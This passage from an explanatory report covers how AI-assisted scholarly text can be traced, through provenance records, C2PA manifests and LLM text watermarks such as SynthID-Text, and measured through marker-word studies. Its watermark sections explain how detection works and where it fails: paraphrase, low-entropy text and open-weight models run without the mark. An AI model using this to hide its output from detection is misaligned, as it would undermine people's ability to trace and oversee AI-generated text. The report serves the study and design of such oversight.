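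Deleting the `used(ex:extraction, ex:paper, -)` and `wasDerivedFrom` lines breaks the link between the count and the paper. The reader can still see that the model produced the number 20 on 2 March, on the reviewer's behalf, and that the pooled result depends on it, and she can still redo the calculation with 35. But she can't tell which file the model read, or whether it read one at all. It might have used the old paper, misread the corrected one or made the number up. If it misread the paper or made the number up, the team would need to recheck everything it extracted.

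Finding "20" in the old paper would make that paper the likely source but wouldn't prove it, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues' mismatched numbers showed. The date may help more, because if the correction came out in April, a model that ran on 2 March can't have read it. This inference depends on the record's times being right, so the record would be good evidence only if the team had signed and timestamped it.

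### Packages and single claims

The record also has to stay with the files it describes. A *research object* is a package that holds a study's data, code, workflow and results, and information about how they relate. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) describes the RO-Crate format as a lightweight way to label such materials so that software can read them. A research object for the meta-analysis could contain both trial papers, the extracted counts, the pooling code and the PROV record, which is enough for a reader to rerun the calculation.

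A nanopublication does something similar for a single claim. The team could publish the statement that the pooled risk ratio is 0.67, with the PROV record as its provenance, and any database that copied the whole nanopublication would also copy that history. Like the full package, the nanopublication wouldn't prevent someone from entering a wrong number. It would be easier to reuse, but a reader would have to follow its links to check the arithmetic.

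### C2PA and the problem of plain text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has a format called Content Credentials that combines a description of a file's history with a signature. Under version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026), software first collects *assertions*, which are statements about, for example, how someone made or edited the file. It lists these in a data structure that C2PA calls a "claim", then signs the claim. The assertions, claim and signature together form a *manifest*, which is usually stored inside the file.

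One assertion contains a hash of the content, called a *hard binding*, so any later change to the content breaks the match. When someone edits the file with suitable software, the software adds a new manifest and keeps the old one, which builds a chain of custody. A *soft binding* is a looser identifier, either an approximate fingerprint of the content or an invisible watermark. If the file has lost its manifest, the soft binding can help software find it in an online repository.

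Under C2PA's principles, software checks only that provenance data belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with. The principles rule out judging whether the data are good or bad. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, similarly warns that valid provenance is not proof of truth and that a reader's trust has to rest on the signer.

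IPTC, a standards body for the news media, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) that only hardware and software tools may now sign manifests. Publishers state their identity in an additional assertion, which they sign with a second certificate. The main signature on a paper might therefore identify a word processor, and readers would need the second signature to know which journal vouched for the text.

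Plain text has nowhere to put a manifest. Young and colleagues considered secure metadata practical only for text in formats that can hold it, such as Office documents and PDFs. Yet C2PA had already added a method for plain text to its specification, and two Unicode experts objected to that method in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026).

The method uses *variation selectors*, invisible characters that normally select a particular form of the character before them. Unicode has 256 of these, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can encode a manifest as a run of invisible characters. Constable and Hadley argue that this breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors, though they concede it is unlikely to interfere with search or text shaping. They suspect that the EU's AI Act created some of the urgency, because it requires AI companies to mark generated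 text in a machine-readable way.

According to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 of the C2PA specification has three methods for text. Software can encode a manifest in invisible characters, or it can put the manifest or a link to it in a comment, as in source code, or in the header of a web page. C2PA reserves the invisible characters for cases where nothing else is feasible, according to the documentation of another software library, *c2pa_unstructured_text*.

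They also take three or four bytes each to store, so a manifest of 10,000 bytes would grow to about 39,000. The software puts them at the end of the text, so copying a whole article includes the manifest, but copying a sentence from the middle does not. Copying only the last paragraph may include the manifest too, but its hash won't match the shorter text. C2PA's guidance for text offers the alternative of storing the manifest in an outside repository.

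### Two proposals from 2026

Binkyte and colleagues want researchers to document their use of AI in an *AI research object*, which would contain the model and its version, the settings, the prompts, the outputs and a record of what people changed afterwards. As a demonstration, they made one for the related-work section of a paper. They gave a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, a set of verified references and human-written notes. They instructed it in the prompt to cite nothing else and to flag any claim that the notes didn't support.

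A one-page inspection card lists the run's model, settings and released files, and the SHA-256 hash of the input notes. It also includes a statement that the researchers verified every claim and reference. An auditor who later receives the notes can use the hash to confirm that they are unchanged, but has to take the statement about verification on trust. The record isn't enough to reproduce the text exactly, because an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt.

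Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstration was much tidier than ordinary practice, in which an author may ask several chatbots dozens of questions over a few months. They have not yet tested whether reviewers find such records useful.

Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, address a different weakness, which is that someone can change a claim after it has been approved. Suppose an editor approves "the drug halved the risk in this trial", and someone then changes it to "the drug halves the risk". The evidence and approval on file are both authentic, but they apply to the earlier sentence. Their protocol, PAC-2026, would therefore issue a permit that covers one exact version and that a publisher could use only once.

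To get the permit, a publication has to pass six checks. They cover the evidence, the analysis runs and their outputs, the disclosure of measurements, human approval, the match between the approved version and what readers see, and later changes in status such as corrections. If one check fails or can't be carried out, strong results on the others can't make up for it. Once a publication passes, an outsider should be able to reconstruct the basis for publishing it and dispute that basis without relying on the publisher's unrecorded knowledge.

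Tiltack and colleagues tested the logic of PAC-2026 with ten computer models, which explored 110,764 safe states. Another 76 deliberately unsafe configurations failed as expected. They also compared PAC-2026 with a system they assembled from existing software-security tools. The assembled system lacked three of the protections but, after repairs, matched PAC-2026 on the tested cases, so a journal might not need a new protocol. No journal has tried PAC-2026, and no outside group has shown that it can build a working version from the specification alone.

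Exact records can also preserve a bad decision. Tiltack and colleagues cite a study in which a checking program already in use accepted 291 of 302 answers that the study had labelled unsupported. A permit system would have linked each of these mistaken approvals to the exact text it covered.

### What is in use

| System | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hashes, signatures and timestamps | In everyday use; US federal rules provide for certified hash comparisons |
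| PROV, RO-Crate and nanopublications | Established formats, but not a standard part of submitting a paper |
| C2PA for images and video | In cameras, editing software and AI image generators, but rare in IPTC's sample |
| C2PA for plain text | Specified, with working software libraries |
| AI research objects | A proposal with one demonstration |
| PAC-2026 | A research prototype without a field test |

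Even for images, C2PA manifests are available but rarely used. By July 2026, IPTC's crawl of websites, many of them news outlets, had found a manifest in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%), according to its *C2PA content credentials*. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own site, and another no longer matched its hash because the image had been changed after signing.

Dougherty and Kiesler knew of no widely accepted standard for recording AI assistance in manuscript submission systems (*A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, 2026). Software developers are further ahead. For example, the download page for Encypher's library lists each file's SHA-256 hash, the exact version of the source code, the automated process that built the package and an entry in a public log.

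### Objections

Keeping these records takes money and time. IPTC puts the price of a publisher's identity certificate at hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and expects most of the expense to come from adding signing to existing systems. Binkyte and colleagues worry about the work for authors and reviewers, so they suggest automating the logs and recording only uses of AI that materially influence the results. This would save a lot of effort, but it leaves the author to decide which uses were material.

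Confidentiality is easier to protect, at least in part. Prompts can contain unpublished findings or patients' details, and in 2023 the Harvard Library Innovation Lab warned that signed records of chatbot output could reveal too much about what users had submitted. Binkyte and colleagues propose giving reviewers a summary and the hashes, and giving the redacted logs only to trusted auditors. If a dispute arose, the author could produce the full log and show that it matched the hash she had published.

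A hash alone can hide the contents of a long transcript, which nobody could guess, but it hides short entries badly. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in under a minute, so anyone could recover a time from its hash by finding the match. Adding a secret random number to the entry before hashing prevents this.

Logs that are false or incomplete from the start are a more serious problem. An author can invent a log, or keep an otherwise accurate one that omits the conversation in which the LLM proposed the main idea. Timestamps prevent her from rewriting the log later, but not from falsifying it as she creates it. Having the AI company sign the output, as the Harvard lab proposed, would make invented conversations harder to pass off as real, but it wouldn't reveal omitted ones.

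Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline device, such as a camera, can't provide high-confidence provenance without secure hardware to protect the signing process. Secure hardware would help less with writing. A trusted keyboard could prove that someone typed a sentence, but not whether they copied it from a chatbot on another screen.

A signed record still makes some lies riskier, because it commits a named person to a specific account. If the meta-analysis team falsely recorded that the count of 20 came from the corrected paper, any reader could open the journal's copy and see that the count is 35. Readers couldn't check a false account of private drafting this way, because private drafting leaves no outside copy.

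Finally, text loses its metadata when people copy it. IPTC notes that C2PA metadata is removable by design, since many tools strip it for legitimate reasons. It hopes that missing metadata will eventually suggest that content might not be trustworthy. At present, its absence means very little, because almost no images in IPTC's sample had the metadata and papers that predate the standard were published without it.

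One response is to search for the text itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* proposes showing readers where else on the internet the same words appear. It also suggests, as an option, that search engines index the output of free chatbots, but acknowledges that this output might identify users even after companies removed personal details. The Harvard lab suggested a shared database in which AI companies would deposit hashes of what their models generate.

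Hashing and exact search both depend on the wording staying much the same. With an ordinary hash, one extra comma prevents a match, and looser matching methods tolerate only slight changes. An exact search fails once someone paraphrases the text. It also fails for a short, common sentence such as "the drug halves the risk of heart attack", which may match many pages unrelated to its source. Watermarks instead put the signal into the model's choice of words, so at least some of it can survive copying.

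## Watermarks in theory and in trials

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words an LLM chooses. After "the drug halved the", a model might give "risk" a probability of 60%, "rate" 30% and "incidence" 10%, and it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermarking system uses a secret key to influence the pick. The pattern builds up over many words, and someone with the key can look for it later.

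### The green list

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known scheme in 2023. As *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) sets it out, the scheme works like this:

1. Before the model picks a token, software combines the key with the preceding text and uses the result to select part of the vocabulary, the *green list*.
2. The software adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token. The model then picks a token as usual.
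3. A detector with the key later reconstructs the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model.

The bonus multiplies a green token's odds relative to non-green tokens by $e^\delta$. If δ is 1 and "rate" is the only green word of the three, its probability rises from 30% to 54%. The next position has a different green list, so the scheme doesn't favour "rate" throughout the text.

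A person writing without the key also uses green tokens, but only as often as chance predicts. The detector measures the excess:

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $G$ is the number of green tokens, $T$ is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of tokens expected to be green by chance. The numerator is the excess of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that excess, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

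If γ is 0.5, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens would have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A passage with 130 green tokens therefore has a z of about 4.2. About one in 75,000 unmarked passages would have at least that many.

Suppose a passage has 13 green tokens out of 20, the same proportion. Chance predicts 10, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so z is only about 1.3. An unmarked passage would have at least this many green tokens 13% of the time, so the result doesn't show whether the passage is watermarked. The usual table for z gives 9% because the z-test assumes large samples, as *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) points out. The 13% comes from the binomial distribution, which gives exact probabilities for counts of independent coin tosses. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) uses this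 distribution for unmarked text.

At a green share of 65%, z equals $0.3\sqrt{T}$, so a passage needs about 178 tokens to reach a z of 4. The sentence "The drug halves the risk of heart attack" has eight words and roughly as many tokens. Even if all eight tokens were green, about one in 256 unmarked sentences of that length would also be all green by chance, so an unmarked review with 300 such sentences would contain about one.

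Testing the surrounding paragraph wouldn't help much. If 20 of its 200 tokens came from a watermarked model, and 13 of those were green, the paragraph would have about 103 green tokens and a z-score of about 0.4. A journal could therefore use a detector to test a long section of a review, but not to label individual claims.

### False alarms in real text

A result that occurs by chance once in 75,000 times looks conclusive for a single passage, but publishers would test many. Suppose they checked three million papers a year, each with 40 passages of 200 tokens. Even if no AI system had been used to write any of the papers, about 1,600 passages would contain 130 or more green tokens.

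The true number would probably be higher, because the formula treats every token as a separate coin toss, and scholarly prose repeats its technical terms a lot. In a scheme where the green list depends only on the previous token, "attack" is either always green after "heart" or never. If it is green and a 200-token passage contains "heart attack" 15 times, that single chance result is counted 15 times and raises z by about 1.

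Tests on real text confirm that the simple theory is too optimistic about false alarms. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the z-test flagged unmarked text more often than it should at 200 tokens and a γ of 0.5. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) found that the z-scores of unmarked LLM text did not follow the normal curve. Counting each repeated combination once helps, but a journal would still want to measure the false-alarm rate on papers from its own field, ideally ones that predate LLMs.

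### Keeping the model's probabilities

The green list makes the model pick words that it would otherwise have picked less often. A larger δ makes the mark easier to find but the text worse. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed keeping the model's probabilities and changing only the source of the randomness.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares the watermark to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are as varied as they would be with a die, but someone who knows pi and has a list of the moves can work out that the players probably used it.

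SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, belongs to this family. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it chooses each token through a tournament. Software hashes the key with the last four tokens and uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round. It then samples candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher score wins each match, and ties are broken at random. The winners are paired again in the next round and compared on that round's scores, until one token remains and is added to the text.

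Three rounds take eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would take more than a billion, but software can calculate the effect of a round without drawing anything. If a token $x$ has probability $p(x)$ before the round and score $g(x)$, its probability afterwards is

$$p'(x)=p(x)\,\bigl(1+g(x)-S\bigr)$$

where $S$ is the combined probability of all tokens that score 1. Suppose "rate" scores 1 and the other two words score 0. Then $S$ is 0.3, and the probability of "rate" rises from 30% to 51%. With the opposite scores, $S$ is 0.7 and the probability falls to 9%. The two cases are equally likely and average exactly 30%, so over many keys the model uses "rate" as often as it would have without a watermark.

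The detector checks a text by averaging the scores of the text's tokens over all the rounds. The average should be about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

Each match has two competitors because larger matches would make rarer words too common. In a match between two copies of "risk" and one of "rate", for example, "rate" would win 5 times in 12 rather than the fair 4. Google DeepMind also designed a version with larger matches, which gives a stronger watermark but somewhat reduces the quality of the text.

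Even with two competitors, the guarantee holds only on average over many keys, and a real system uses the same key for a long time. When the same four tokens recur, the key would favour the same continuation, which can make the text repetitive. The software therefore leaves a token unmarked if its context has already occurred in that response. It doesn't check earlier responses in the usual configuration, so answers to the same question vary somewhat less than they would without the watermark.

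Google tested this version on live users of its chatbot, Gemini. It sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared user ratings across about 20 million responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. Google then adopted the watermark for Gemini.

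Ratings like these would miss errors that users didn't notice. Dathathri and colleagues also had raters compare answers to 3,000 questions side by side, and the raters saw no difference in correctness or four other qualities. But the test used a small model and questions from a forum for simple explanations, so it is only indirect evidence about specialist writing. On the same model, 30 rounds added 0.57% to the computing time per token.

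Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir designed a mark that is *cryptographically undetectable*. Without the key, no practical computation can distinguish marked output from unmarked output, however often someone queries the model. Their system writes normally until it has made enough unpredictable choices, then uses those choices as the seed for marking the rest. A seed this long will almost never repeat, whereas a sequence of four tokens often does. If each token supplied one bit of unpredictability, a 128-bit seed would use up the first 128 tokens, so this design can't mark a claim on its own either.

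An undetectable watermark is secret but not necessarily durable. Rewriting weakens every kind of text watermark, and the paper *Watermarks in the Sand* proved that, under fairly natural assumptions, no watermark can survive all rewriting that preserves the text's quality.

### Predictable text

A watermark can only work where the model has more than one possible next token. If a token has a probability of 100%, then $S$ equals that token's score, the bracket in the tournament formula equals 1 and the key has no effect. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next. Formulas, exact quotations, reference lists and the names of genes and drugs consist almost entirely of such tokens.

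The green-list signal fades quickly as the model has fewer free choices. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 1, a token comes out green 73% of the time if the model was evenly split between green and red words, and 50% of the time if it had no choice. A text in which about two thirds of the tokens are free choices is therefore about 65% green, like the 200-token passage above. If only one token in ten is a free choice, the green share falls to about 52%, and a passage needs about 7,500 tokens to reach a z of 4.

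*Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related result for its own scheme, which also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. It shows that the test is more likely to detect the watermark when the text has higher entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger and more advanced models tend to have lower entropy when choosing the next token, so their watermarks may be weaker.

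Readers of scholarly work often most want to trace a number, an equation or a quoted sentence, but most of a watermark's signal is in the connecting prose around these, whose origin usually matters least.

### Trials in 2026

Some recent work deals with models that don't write from left to right. A diffusion language model can fill in several positions at once, and different sequences of steps can lead to the same final text, so a detector can't reconstruct which tokens were already there when the model chose a given word. *TIDEmark* (2026) proposes getting around this by marking blocks of tokens jointly.

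Other researchers are trying to adapt the watermark to the task. In *Constitution-Guided Watermarking*, Aremu, Poppi and Lukas (2026) had the provider write rules in ordinary language, which a monitor used to choose a watermark setting for each request. On requests prone to misuse, the system detected more paraphrased text than fixed settings did, at the same text quality. It exempted all editing requests, so an author who wanted only her grammar corrected would not have her text watermarked. The exemption would depend on the monitor classifying requests correctly.

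Watermarking also needs to be fast when a company serves millions of people, so *Flip, Don't Shuffle* replaces shuffling the whole vocabulary with a separate coin toss for each token. In seven of eight comparisons, its watermarks showed no measurable difference in strength from those of the original method.

The largest new deployment is Anthropic's. In August 2026 the company announced that future models would carry a version of SynthID-Text, and by early December it had extended the mark to many older ones. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark applies worldwide, including to text that customers generate through other companies' cloud services. On some older models it may be unreliable when users change certain settings. Anthropic reports that the mark had no effect on content, creativity or readability in its internal tests, but it has not published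 a trial on the scale of Google's.

### Who has to take part

A watermark detector works only on text from companies that add watermarks. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's marking efforts focused mainly on images and audio rather than text. Readers have to rely on detectors that judge style when text comes from an unmarked model.

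Open-weight models are harder to watermark, because anyone can download them and run them with their own software. SynthID-Text changes how the software picks tokens, not the model's weights, so it marks nothing if the user's software doesn't include it. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) proposes building the mark into the weights instead. The first draft of an EU code of practice suggested this for open-weight models, according to Cooley's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025). During work on the second draft, WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, urged the drafters to keep the measure.

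Most watermarking schemes use the same key to add the mark and to detect it, so anyone who has the key could produce marked text and pass it off as the model's. Companies therefore have a good reason to keep the key secret and check text on request themselves. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) develops marks that the public can check. In such a design, the key for checking is public, as with a digital signature. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) also uses signatures, to stop outsiders from forging a mark.

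Anthropic's detector is currently in private preview for eligible organisations. The company's examples include regulators, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational bodies. Scholarly journals are not among the examples but may well qualify. The law firm PLMJ explains that the EU code restricts watermark detection in free-form text to specialists because detection is less reliable in such text. A journal that used a company's online detector would have to send the company unpublished manuscripts, which reviewers and authors expect the journal to keep confidential.

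The journal then has to decide what a positive result means. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, point out that two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, differ even on grammar correction, which ICLR required authors to declare in 2026 and NeurIPS did not. They argue that a watermark is highly informative if the rules prohibit model-written prose, but uninformative if they allow disclosed AI drafting.

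They also warn about base rates. Suppose 50 of 10,000 reviewers let an LLM write their reviews against the rules, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 48 offenders and 100 innocent people. A journal could avoid most of these errors on long texts by requiring a higher score. A higher score wouldn't help a reviewer who wrote her own assessment and had a model translate it with the journal's permission, because her text does carry the watermark.

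Anthropic warns that text proofread by a model can carry a detectable watermark, but explains that a few corrections may be too few to detect. Whether the watermark is detectable depends on the length of the text and how much the model changed.

### Legal duties

| Jurisdiction | Start date | Rule for text |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 August 2026; older systems had until 2 December 2026 | Providers must mark output in machine-readable form and make it detectable |
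| China | 1 September 2025 | Providers must attach visible labels in many cases and put a label in file metadata; watermarks are encouraged |
| California | 2 August 2026, under a 2025 amendment | None; the duty covers images, video and audio |

The EU imposes its duty through Article 50 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary way to comply with it. By the end of July 2026 about 190 organisations had signed the code, and the Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that accepted the section for providers. Companies that don't sign still have the duty and must show that their own measures are adequate.

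According to IPTC, the code calls for both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, with output logging optional. Someone checking a text now has to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt a common way of directing a query to the right detector.

The law requires much less than tracing claims. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) do not require providers to keep a full provenance chain. They exempt source code and very short outputs, such as single words and captions. They also exempt systems that a laboratory builds solely for scientific research, and the outputs of those systems, unless someone uses them for another purpose. Complete open-source systems must comply, but a model released only as a component is exempt. The law firm Stephenson Harwood also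 lists AI-generated translations as exempt, though Anthropic marks them anyway.

A separate EU rule requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule exempts text that has undergone human review and for which somebody holds editorial responsibility. A journal article that editors and reviewers had properly examined would normally be exempt, so its readers might see no label even if the text carried a watermark.

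China's rules rely more on labels that people can see. They also require online platforms to check uploaded files for metadata labels and to tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated. An author who copies only the sentence she needs from a chatbot's answer leaves behind the label at the top. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool, but again the requirement does not cover text.

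### Wording and claims

*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) surveys watermarks as a form of provenance. A detected watermark is evidence that a particular company's model generated many of the words in a text, but it doesn't identify the user, the prompt or the papers that the model used.

When a model translates a report, the wording and the claims come from different sources. Suppose a cardiologist runs a drug trial, writes the report in Spanish and has Claude translate it. The whole translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every English word, although the data and conclusions are hers.

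A reviewer in Berlin reads an LLM's summary of the report. The summary states that the drug halves the risk of heart attack but doesn't mention that all the patients were over 60. She repeats the claim in German in her own words, with the same omission. Her sentence carries no watermark, even though she took the claim from the model.

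## Measurements of AI-assisted text in published papers

Readers can rarely test a published paper for a watermark, because most of the models that authors used between 2023 and 2025 didn't add one. Researchers have instead looked for words that LLMs overuse. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 such words. "Underscores" appeared in 0.8% of the articles from 2021 and in 22.8% of those from 2025.

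The tracked words also began to appear together. According to an abstract in infoDOCKET's *How Much Are LLMs Changing the Language of Academic Papers After ChatGPT?* (2025), nearly half of the biomedical papers from 2024 that used any of these words also used "underscore", up from 3–14% before ChatGPT. A new research topic could make one word popular, but it would be unlikely to make "underscore", "pivotal" and "delve" popular in the same papers.

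### From word counts to a share of papers

Suppose that LLMs helped with a share β of all papers. Let $p$ be the share of unassisted papers that contain a marker word, $r$ the share of assisted papers that contain it, and $q$ the share of all papers that contain it. Then

$$q=(1-\beta)p+\beta r \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \beta=\frac{q-p}{r-p}$$

Anyone with the papers can count $q$. Researchers estimate $p$ by extending the word's trend from the years before ChatGPT. They don't know $r$, because nobody has a list of the assisted papers. But $r$ can't be more than 1, and setting it to 1 makes the denominator as large as possible and the answer as small as possible. As long as LLMs use the word more than people do,

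$$\beta\ge\frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

In *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) use the word "these" to estimate the minimum share of biomedical abstracts written with LLM assistance. The word appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. The minimum share is 0.17/0.67, or 25%, which assumes that every assisted abstract contained "these". If only 80% did, the true share would be 0.17/0.47, or 36%.

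Earlier studies often used only the gap $q-p$, which is 17 points here. The gap is a weaker bound because it leaves out assisted abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. Kobak and colleagues used it in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025) and concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. The study covered more than 15 million abstracts, according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts* (2025).

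Another approach is to measure $r$ by having an LLM write or edit sample texts and counting its words. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of method on 1.1 million papers and preprints in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. The result depends on the model and the prompt. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two teams using this approach estimated the share of AI-assisted computer-science abstracts in early 2024 at 18% and 35%.

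### Sets of words

A set of marker words gives a tighter lower bound on the share of AI-assisted papers than a single word does. Researchers count a paper if it contains at least one word from the set. If the set is large, nearly every assisted paper contains one of its words, so setting $r$, the share of assisted papers that contain one, to 1 lowers the bound very little. If 80% of unassisted papers would contain a word from the set and 96% of all papers do, the bound is 0.16/0.20, or 80%, even though the two percentages differ by only 16 points.

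But a large set also pushes $p$ towards 1, where small errors in $p$ change the bound a lot. If the expected share is really 84%, the bound in this example falls to 75%, and if it is 90%, the bound falls to 60%.

Holzwarth and colleagues started with 379 marker words from the earlier study and built sets of different sizes by leaving out words above different frequency cutoffs. They discarded any set whose bound had a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and took the highest remaining bound. They treated it as an estimate of β rather than a minimum, because almost every paper contained a word from the chosen set.

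In tests on simulated collections of 100,000 documents, the procedure recovered the known share of AI-assisted documents to within two percentage points every time. The simulation kept people's word habits fixed, so $p$ was known. It therefore tested the algebra and the choice of set, but not whether a trend from 2018 to 2022 still predicts human writing in 2025.

### The biomedical estimate

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to 1,194,287 open-access papers in PubMed Central, a database of biomedical literature. The estimated share with LLM assistance was 19% for 2023, 52% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. For December 2025 it was 89%, with a standard error of three percentage points. According to 王 (2026), in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, Kobak at first thought the team had made a mistake. The result is at least close to that of a survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents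 in mid-2025 said they used LLMs for help with writing.

A paper counts as AI-assisted if an LLM helped with any part of it, so longer texts are more likely to count. To compare sections fairly, the team took random 255-word passages. In December 2025, an estimated 68% of Discussion passages and 32% of Methods passages were AI-assisted. The estimate for whole Results sections was 58%, which worries Kobak because LLMs can make up data.

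The estimates for 2025 also varied widely by the first author's country:

| Country | Estimated share with LLM assistance |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 85% |
| China | 82% |
| United States | 39% |
| United Kingdom | 28% |

These figures come from a smaller set of words, which gives 68% for the whole collection instead of 77%. They are therefore better for comparing countries than for judging the level in any one country. The British figure has a standard error of seven points. In 2022, 91% of British papers already contained a word from the set, which left little room for an increase.

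Some of the difference may also lie in how well authors hide their use. In their earlier study, quoted in Mind Matters (2025), Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that native speakers may use LLMs just as often but be better at removing the unnatural words. In *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of AI-generated sentences in biomedical papers and found a much smaller gap. Between 2021 and 2024, the share rose from 4% to 20% in non-English-speaking countries and from 6% to 17% in English-speaking ones. The 2021 figures are presumably false positives, since ChatGPT didn't exist yet.

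### Why the figures range from 12% to 89%

In *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026), the sociologist Kyle Siler estimated the share of AI-assisted papers in 2025 at 57%. The study covered 7.3 million articles from four publishers in many fields. Siler counted marker words per 1,000 words in each paper and compared the distribution after 2022 with the earlier one. Holzwarth and colleagues consider 57% too low, because an AI-assisted paper with few marker words looks the same as an older paper written without AI. The samples also differ, and Siler found large differences between fields and publishers.

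AI-text detectors give lower figures. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She ran the commercial detector Pangram on papers from 13 biomedical journals. Pangram, which scores overlapping passages of several hundred words, flagged at least one passage in 12.4% of the 2025 papers and classified 6 of 5,077 papers as fully AI-generated.

The study included two checks of Pangram's accuracy. Pangram flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021. Richard She also deleted sections from ten old papers and had LLMs rewrite them. Pangram classified every rewritten section from three of the models as fully AI-generated, but only 24 of 30 from a version of ChatGPT that had just come out.

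So false alarms probably explain very little of the 12.4%. The figure is much lower than Holzwarth's mainly because Pangram looks for whole passages in an LLM's style. An author who has an LLM improve her sentences and then revises them may keep the word "underscores" but no passage that Pangram would flag. The study also left out Methods sections and included selective journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*, where Pangram found very little. The two studies agree on the order of countries. Pangram flagged 32% of papers from South Korea, 26% from China and 7.4% from the United States.

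| Study | Texts | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Excess papers with marker words | At least 13.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers, 2025 | Signs of LLM assistance anywhere | 77% (89% in December) |
| Siler | Articles from four publishers, 2025 | Papers dense in marker words, compared with the years before LLMs | 57% |
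| She | Papers from 13 biomedical journals, 2025 | At least one passage that a detector flags | 12.4% |

Holzwarth's figure is the better starting point for estimating how many authors use LLMs for their prose, and Richard She's is better for estimating how many papers still contain long stretches in an LLM's style. The second figure has probably risen since. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) ran a later version of Pangram on the abstracts of about 226,000 American science and engineering dissertations and found AI writing in none from before 2023 and in 29% of those from 2026.

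### Longer papers and changing vocabulary

Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, tried Holzwarth's estimator on full astronomy papers. It gave 47% for 2025 with 38 marker words, and 51% with ten neutral words, such as "galaxy" and "temperature", for which the correct result was zero.

They attribute this to the length of papers. The typical astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word. If people use a word once every 5,000 words on average, it will appear in about 59% of 4,500-word papers and 72% of 6,400-word papers. Extending the earlier trend should remove some of this effect, but in astronomy it clearly didn't remove enough.

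This is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 89% for whole biomedical papers, but a much weaker reason to doubt the rise, because Holzwarth's passages stayed at 255 words and still gave 68% for the Discussion.

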